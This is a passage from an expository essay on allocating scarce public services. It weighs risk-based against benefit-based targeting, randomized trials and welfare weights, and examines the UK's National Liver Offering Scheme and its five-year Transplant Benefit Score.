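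The researchers tested their method on the same five trials that Sharma and Wilder used, dividing participants into groups by school, earlier earnings, body mass index and other characteristics. On average, the method missed its target at fewer than 5 percent of the possible budgets, and treating one extra group always made up the loss. But these tests were easier than a real trial in two ways. First, the researchers treated the estimates from each full trial as the true effects. The 722 people in the job-training trial, for instance, made up 30 groups of about 24, and with groups that small, chance alone would make the effects appear to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. Second, each simulated observation measured a group's effect directly, with some noise, whereas in a real trial researchers see only one of each participant's two potential outcomes.

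The theorem shows that standard sample-size calculations give larger samples than necessary when the goal is to choose groups. The tests provide little evidence about how many people a real agency would need.

### When more places or better forecasts are worth more

An agency could spend money on more places or on a trial that provides better data. In the four-group example with 100 places, learning which group benefits most would let the agency avert 10 bad outcomes a year instead of 4. If it ranked by risk, it would need 160 places to avert 10, so the information is worth 60 extra places every year. With 300 places, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit avert the same number of bad outcomes, so the information has no value.

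Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on the size of the program. If 200 people from groups A and B apply each year, recruiting 1,500 takes seven and a half years, and the applicants or the program may have changed by then. A small agency might do better to buy places in the program or to run a joint trial with other agencies. A national program could get a result within months and use it for years.

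Perdomo (2024) compared the value of better prediction with that of expanding a program. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, extend this comparison to other choices, such as how much data to collect and how much to give each person. They calculate the welfare a program would produce under many combinations of these choices, then find the best combination a given budget can buy. At that combination, the last dollar spent on each choice does the same amount of good.

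One case is a hypothetical cash program in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. A short poverty survey costs $13 per household and a transfer costs $100, adjusted for local prices. A typical program has data on 20 percent of households and pays 5 percent of them. If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, this program already divides its money well between data and transfers, and the two should grow together. If extra money counts for much more the poorer a household is, the planner should shift money towards data collection. If the planner can also change the size of the transfer, the typical program would do better to pay larger amounts to fewer households.

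In a second case, based on German employment records, the office wants to reach people who will be unemployed for at least a year. Most of the gain from prediction came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency. Once it had those records, the office would generally do better to pay for more places than for more data.

None of these cases includes the value of learning how much the help benefits people. The German one counts how many people at risk the office reaches, whether or not its support helps them. The Ethiopian ones count poor households reached or assume that each transfer raises consumption by its full amount. The advice about data therefore applies to predicting need. If the German office's support did nothing for the people at highest risk, better forecasts and extra places for them would both be wasted, and a trial could be the best use of the money.

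Wilder and Welle argue that learning a program's average effect may matter more than refining its targeting, because it shows which programs are worth funding at all. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that planners who gather more observations to improve their predictions lose the chance to act earlier on noisier ones. The designs that allocate partly by priority and partly at random reduce this problem, because the agency keeps serving people while it learns.

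### Objections to randomizing scarce help

Randomizing gives places to some people who seem less needy than others who miss out. Lee and colleagues write that passing over high-priority applicants would violate the core mandate of many programs, and Wilder and Welle think officials' reluctance to randomize may be justified. The people who lose a place also won't benefit from what the agency learns.

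Rodolfa and colleagues defend the Johnson County trial on three grounds. The outreach was additional, so people in the control group could still get help through every existing route. The team used its full capacity, so the trial didn't reduce the number of people helped. And nobody knew whether people at high risk or people at moderate risk would benefit more.

The first reply doesn't carry over to a program that is someone's only source of help. The second is true of any lottery that fills every place, but it doesn't address the complaint of a person who would have had a place under the old ranking. The third is the most important, because nobody can know that the ranking sends help where it does the most good without knowing who gains most. In the four-group example, a lottery for 100 places averts more bad outcomes than the risk ranking does, even before anyone learns from it. The third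 reply weakens as evidence accumulates, and an agency that has learned who gains most should stop randomizing.

It also doesn't persuade people who think the worst-off have a claim to help even if others would gain more. For them, every place that goes to someone at lower risk is a loss, which a mixed design can limit but not remove. In the earlier table, moving from strict ranking to chances of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent means about 12 more of every 100 people heading for a bad outcome go without a place.

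Refusing to randomize also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Based on observational studies, doctors prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease, and only a randomized trial revealed the danger.

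## Deciding what counts as benefit

Ranking people by risk is the wrong objective if an agency wants the largest total improvement from its places, but not if it wants to put the people in the worst position first. Trials can't settle which aim is right, though they can measure what an agency gives up by choosing either one.

### Giving extra weight to the worst-off

Many positions between these two aims fit one general form, in which the agency picks the rule that maximizes total welfare:

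Σ W(Yᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is person i's outcome under the rule, and W converts outcomes into welfare. If W is a straight line, an improvement counts the same for everyone and the agency should rank people by benefit. If W rises but gradually flattens, it has *diminishing returns*, and the same improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The Kenyan cash study used one such function. Another common choice is:

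W(y) = y^(1 − η) / (1 − η), or ln y when η = 1

The number η sets how quickly W flattens, and at zero W is a straight line.

Suppose an agency has one place in a housing program. A man who has slept rough for years would be housed for 2 of the next 12 months without the place and 4 with it. A recently evicted tenant would be housed for 8 months without it and 11 with it. The tenant gains more, but a little extra weight reverses the choice:

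| η | Welfare gain, rough sleeper | Welfare gain, evicted tenant | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Tenant |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.98 | Rough sleeper |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | Rough sleeper |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | Rough sleeper |

The choice changes at an η of about 0.35. At that value, an extra day of housing counts about 1.6 times as much for someone housed 2 months a year as for someone housed 8 months.

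Giving strong weight to the worst-off is still different from ranking by risk. Imagine another applicant who would be housed for one month without the place and only three days longer with it. This applicant has the worst outlook, but comes ahead of the rough sleeper only if η is above about 3.1. An agency that gives the worst-off absolute priority would choose this applicant however small the gain, though even that agency has no reason to give a place to someone who gains nothing.

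Diminishing returns don't change the ranking when the outcome is yes or no. W then takes only two values, so the average gain in welfare is (W(1) − W(0)) · τ(x), which ranks people as τ(x) does. To favor group A in the earlier four-group example, the agency would have to apply W to people's chances of a good outcome rather than to the outcomes themselves. The intervention raises that chance from 20 to 24 percent in group A and from 50 to 60 percent in group B. If W is the logarithm, the two groups tie because each chance grows by a fifth, and if W has more sharply diminishing returns than the logarithm, group A comes first.

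A planner can also count only the people who end up worst off. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* covers objectives of this kind, such as the average welfare of the bottom quarter. In the four-group example, a planner who maximized the bottom quarter's average would give all 100 places to group A, while one who used the bottom half would give them to group B. In practice, putting more weight on low outcomes shifted college places towards people with lower welfare in one dataset, but left the assignments unchanged in data from a job-training experiment.

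### Priority, rights and desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the idea behind these weights the *priority view*: a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One objection is that people who didn't know which group they would be in would have reason to choose benefit-based targeting. In the four-group example with 100 places, 166 of the 400 people have a bad outcome under risk-based targeting and 160 under benefit-based targeting, so someone equally likely to be any of them would be safer under benefit-based targeting. Defenders of the priority view reply that taking a gamble with your own life is different from trading one person's benefit for another's, since the people in group A who miss out get nothing in return.

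A more practical objection is that a risk score may not identify the worst-off. A customer who is likely to cancel a phone contract isn't disadvantaged, and a defendant who is likely to miss court may be better off than one who is certain to appear. The priority view supports ranking by risk only when the predicted outcome is a large part of how badly someone's life is going. That is plausible for homelessness or early death, but not for cancelling a phone contract.

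The rights-based argument is that people in grave danger have a claim to help, and that this claim is no weaker when someone else would respond better. Many public programs exist because of this idea. But the people in group B also face a 50 percent chance of the bad outcome, so they have claims too, and risk-based targeting leaves six more claims unmet. Rights seem to support a guaranteed minimum, such as a bed for everyone tonight, better than they support a particular order for scarce places above that minimum.

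Arguments about who deserves help consider how people came to need it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients found it especially unfair for a transplant scheme to disadvantage the young. Younger patients were often born with liver disease, while older patients more often developed it through choices such as drinking. Johnson and Zhang (2022), whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that priority categories for US housing vouchers partly reflect old ideas about the "deserving poor", along with preferences for local people and people in poor health.

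The idea that patients should get what they deserve gives little support to risk-based targeting, because a risk score doesn't record whose fault the risk is. The idea is also hard to apply. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, doubt that any committee would want to decide how large a penalty drinkers should get. Past drinking can still matter if it predicts that a new liver will fail. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers predictions of patients' behavior as a way to get more benefit from scarce organs. Such predictions concern how much a transplant will help, not what the patient deserves, though a patient who is turned down may see the decision as a judgment of what they deserve.

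### What people choose when they ration housing

An agency could try to infer its welfare weights from people's choices. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts recruited online which homeless households should get limited housing assistance. Given figures for vulnerability or expected outcomes, participants were very consistent in favoring either the more vulnerable household or the one that would make better use of intensive help. But when participants saw predicted outcomes, about a third of the preferences for the more vulnerable household changed to preferences for better outcomes. So a survey can show how people choose given certain information, but it may not provide a fixed weight that an agency can build into its software.

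Caseworkers often have to serve the most vulnerable first, while their managers may judge them by how many people stay housed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who normally follows a rule but can override it a limited number of times. In each period, two households compete for one place, which goes to the worse-off household unless the caseworker overrides the rule. The caseworker should override only if the extra gain is larger than the value of saving the override for later.

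Suppose two periods remain, the caseworker has one override left, and households' gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Saving the override for the last period yields an average extra gain of 5, so the caseworker should use it now only if the extra gain exceeds 5, which happens about 30 percent of the time. That percentage depends on the shape of the distribution, so it stays the same if all gains double. If a few households gain far more than the rest, the caseworker should wait longer for one of them.

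In this model, the rule picks the household with the smaller gain half the time because Pokharel and colleagues assume that need and gain are unrelated, so the model can't show how often the two conflict in reality. They also examined records from homeless services in St. Louis, where overrides towards a type of housing became more common after places in it opened up. Overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, possibly because of staffing and intake schedules. The records don't show whether the households favored by overrides were the ones that housing helped most.

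### How the UK liver scheme measures benefit

A benefit objective can also be misspecified. Most countries have traditionally given livers to the patients who need them most urgently. In March 2018, the United Kingdom introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), which ranks most patients by benefit. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes it as apparently the first to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

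The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals. Ranking by *need* prioritizes the sickest patients, ranking by *utility* prioritizes those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by *benefit* prioritizes those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. In a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

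NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure for livers from donors who died of brain death. Patients in special categories, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed, come first. If none of them takes the liver, a random draw usually decides which of two lists gets the offer. The main list, which covers chronic liver disease and hepatocellular carcinoma (a liver cancer), has a 90 percent chance of getting it. The other list is for patients with less common problems, ranked by waiting time.

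On the main list, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient whose blood group is suitable and whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's. The score uses six facts about the donor and 16 about the patient, including age, blood test results and any tumors. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Hospitals themselves choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

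The score compares how long the patient would live with this liver and without a transplant, but it counts only the next five years. If S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t years with the transplant and S₀(t) is the chance without it, the score is in effect:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Each integral is the average number of the next five years that the patient would live. The developers chose five years because that much follow-up was readily available, according to a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote. But the aim in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* is to gain more years of life, with no mention of a five-year limit. Two invented patients illustrate the difference:

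| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Gain within five years | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total remaining years, with a transplant | 12 | 30 |
| Total remaining years, without | 2.5 | 6 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 9.5 | 24 |

The five-year limit also makes the score behave much like a risk score. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so Narayanan and colleagues put expected survival with a transplant, counted only up to five years, at about 4.5 years for most groups. The score subtracts each patient's expected survival without a transplant from nearly the same number, so it ranks patients almost entirely by how soon they would die without one. The researchers conclude that the scheme mostly assesses need, even though predicting survival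 after a transplant was a main reason for introducing it.

### The dispute over younger patients and patients with cancer

A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would understate what younger patients gain. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger people were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Trivedi said that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a finding that some older patients too well to meet the waiting list's minimum criteria would outscore many younger patients with very severe disease.

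A longer horizon would help younger patients, but it might not put the youngest adults first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants over a longer period. The difference in survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 or older. Young adults lived longest after a transplant, but they also lived longest without one, which narrowed the difference. The comparison was not randomized, and the measure still excludes survival beyond some point, which understates the gains of people with decades to live.

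The score also produced strange results for cancer, which Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticized in the Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the score predicted that a patient on the waiting list would live longer with cancer than without it, all else equal. During most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

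This probably happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. If the cancer patients in the data were healthier in other ways, their model would predict longer survival for any patient it was applied to. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* uses a single model for both groups, which puts their benefits on the same scale.

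Surgeons and liver specialists in Leeds and London defended the scheme in the same journal (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' post, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score reduced deaths on the waiting list. Recurrence is a reason for some cancer patients to wait, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's record should lengthen predicted survival.

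NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after a transplant was no worse. Mortality also became more equal across ages as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, before the scheme 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent.

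Neither comparison isolates the effect of ranking by benefit. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, which may have helped patients in regions with long queues, and the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of the period.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage for cancer patients. In May 2023, it stopped the score from taking into account whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It then set up a wider review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report in September 2025, endorses recommendations to base the score on need, including quality of life, to stop using age without adjustment, and to let patients appeal. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties.

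Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Lancet criticism, would help lead the changes. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score. If the health service adopts the draft's approach, a well-known example of benefit-based targeting will return to a form of ranking by need. The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because the score already measured mostly need.

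### Which outcomes to count

The liver score counts only survival, so it leaves out the benefit of ending time on the waiting list, which patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis describe as "years lost". Suppose a year in good health after a transplant counts as 0.8 and a year on the waiting list as 0.5. Within five years, the older patient in the table then gains 4.5 × 0.8 − 2.0 × 0.5 = 2.6, and the younger patient gains 4.5 × 0.8 − 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.85. The older patient still comes first, but the gap is half as large as when only survival counts.

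Narayanan and colleagues point out that adjusting for quality of life creates another problem. If a lasting disability lowers the value of each year, saving a disabled person's life counts as a smaller benefit than saving a nondisabled person's. An agency can avoid this by giving full value to every year of life saved and adding separate credit for symptoms the treatment relieves. Whether to do so is a value judgment that better data can't settle.

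Side effects require a similar choice. Suppose a drug lowers one patient's risk of a heart attack by 4 percentage points but raises the risk of a serious side effect by 4. It lowers another patient's risk of a heart attack by 2 points with no side effects. The patient with the larger reduction should come first only if a side effect is less than half as bad as a heart attack. In general, an agency can rank people by a net benefit:

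net benefit(x) = v₁τ₁(x) + v₂τ₂(x) + …

Here τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) are the treatment's effects on the two outcomes, and v₁ and v₂ are the values the agency gives those outcomes, negative for harms. If treatment costs differ between people, the agency should divide net benefit by expected cost, as in the earlier intensive-care example.

### Effects on other people

An intervention may also affect people who don't get it, for example by changing prices. Munro, Wager and Xu (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, divide an intervention's effect into a *direct effect*, which is what a person gains from treatment while prices stay the same, and an *indirect effect*, which is what that person's treatment does to everyone else. When the number of places isn't fixed, the best targeting rule depends on the sum of the two. An ordinary randomized trial can estimate the direct effect, but estimating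 the indirect effect also requires information about how supply and demand respond to prices.

*Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (Park, 2026) models discount coupons for a good such as healthy food. Suppose two groups of equal size each spend half their income on the good, and one group has three times the income of the other. If a 1 percent rise in price increases supply by 0.5 percent, a 20 percent coupon for the richer group alone raises the market price by about 12 percent in Park's model. The richer group still pays about 10 percent less than before, but the poorer group pays about 12 percent more, and total welfare falls slightly when both groups count equally.

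A coupon for the poorer group alone raises the price by only about 4 percent and increases total welfare. If the poorer group already has coupons, extending them to the richer group produces a small further gain. Park proves that, in the model, treating any group is worth more when other groups are also treated. A ranking that gives each person a fixed benefit can't represent this dependence.

Munro and colleagues avoid having to estimate how prices respond by considering only targeting rules that would leave prices where the original trial left them. Using data from a Mexican cash-transfer experiment, they found one that significantly raised estimated farm income while keeping average land use the same. Park objects that an agency that refuses to let prices change may overlook better policies.

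### When a low estimate should lead to different help

A benefit estimate describes how people respond to a program as it currently operates. Suppose a job-training course is available only in English. Applicants who speak little English gain almost nothing from it, so an accurate model will rank them last. They might gain as much as anyone from a course with an interpreter. If the agency follows the ranking strictly, it will stop enrolling them and never collect data that could change their estimate.

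The barrier may also lie outside the program. If employers discriminate against graduates from some groups, those groups will gain less in wages from the course, and ranking by benefit will give them fewer places. Removing group membership from the model may not help, since other facts in the records can reveal it, and removing it can also hide useful information. Suppose the agency in the four-group example could distinguish groups A and B only by age. Without age, it would estimate the same benefit of 7 points for both, choose group C instead, and avert 9 bad outcomes rather than 10.

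For the liver scheme, Narayanan and colleagues prefer either better data or a limit on how far recipients' ages may depart from what society considers fair. Such a limit usually lowers the total benefit, and the agency can estimate by how much before deciding whether the fairer distribution is worth the loss.

Comparing risk with benefit helps show what a low benefit estimate means. People in group D gain only 1 point because they have little risk to remove, so passing over them does little harm. People in group A gain 4 points and still have a 76 percent chance of a bad outcome afterwards, so the current program isn't solving their problem. An agency that replaces its risk score with a benefit score can no longer tell these groups apart.

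Group A may need a more intensive version of the program. Suppose this version takes up two ordinary places per person and lowers group A's risk by 24 percentage points. With 100 places, the agency could serve 50 people from group A and avert 12 bad outcomes, compared with 10 if it gave group B the ordinary version. If the intensive version lowered group A's risk by only 16 points, it would avert 8, and the agency would have to decide whether helping people at higher risk is worth two more bad outcomes overall.

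Some barriers are easier to remove. In Morocco's Tayssir program, an attendance requirement held back poorer children, and dropping it would be a more obvious response than excluding those children because they gain less. If no version of a program works, an agency may do better to develop and test a new one than to keep refining who gets priority. If the program works but has too few places, Liu and colleagues suggest that adding resources may do more good than changing who gets a place.
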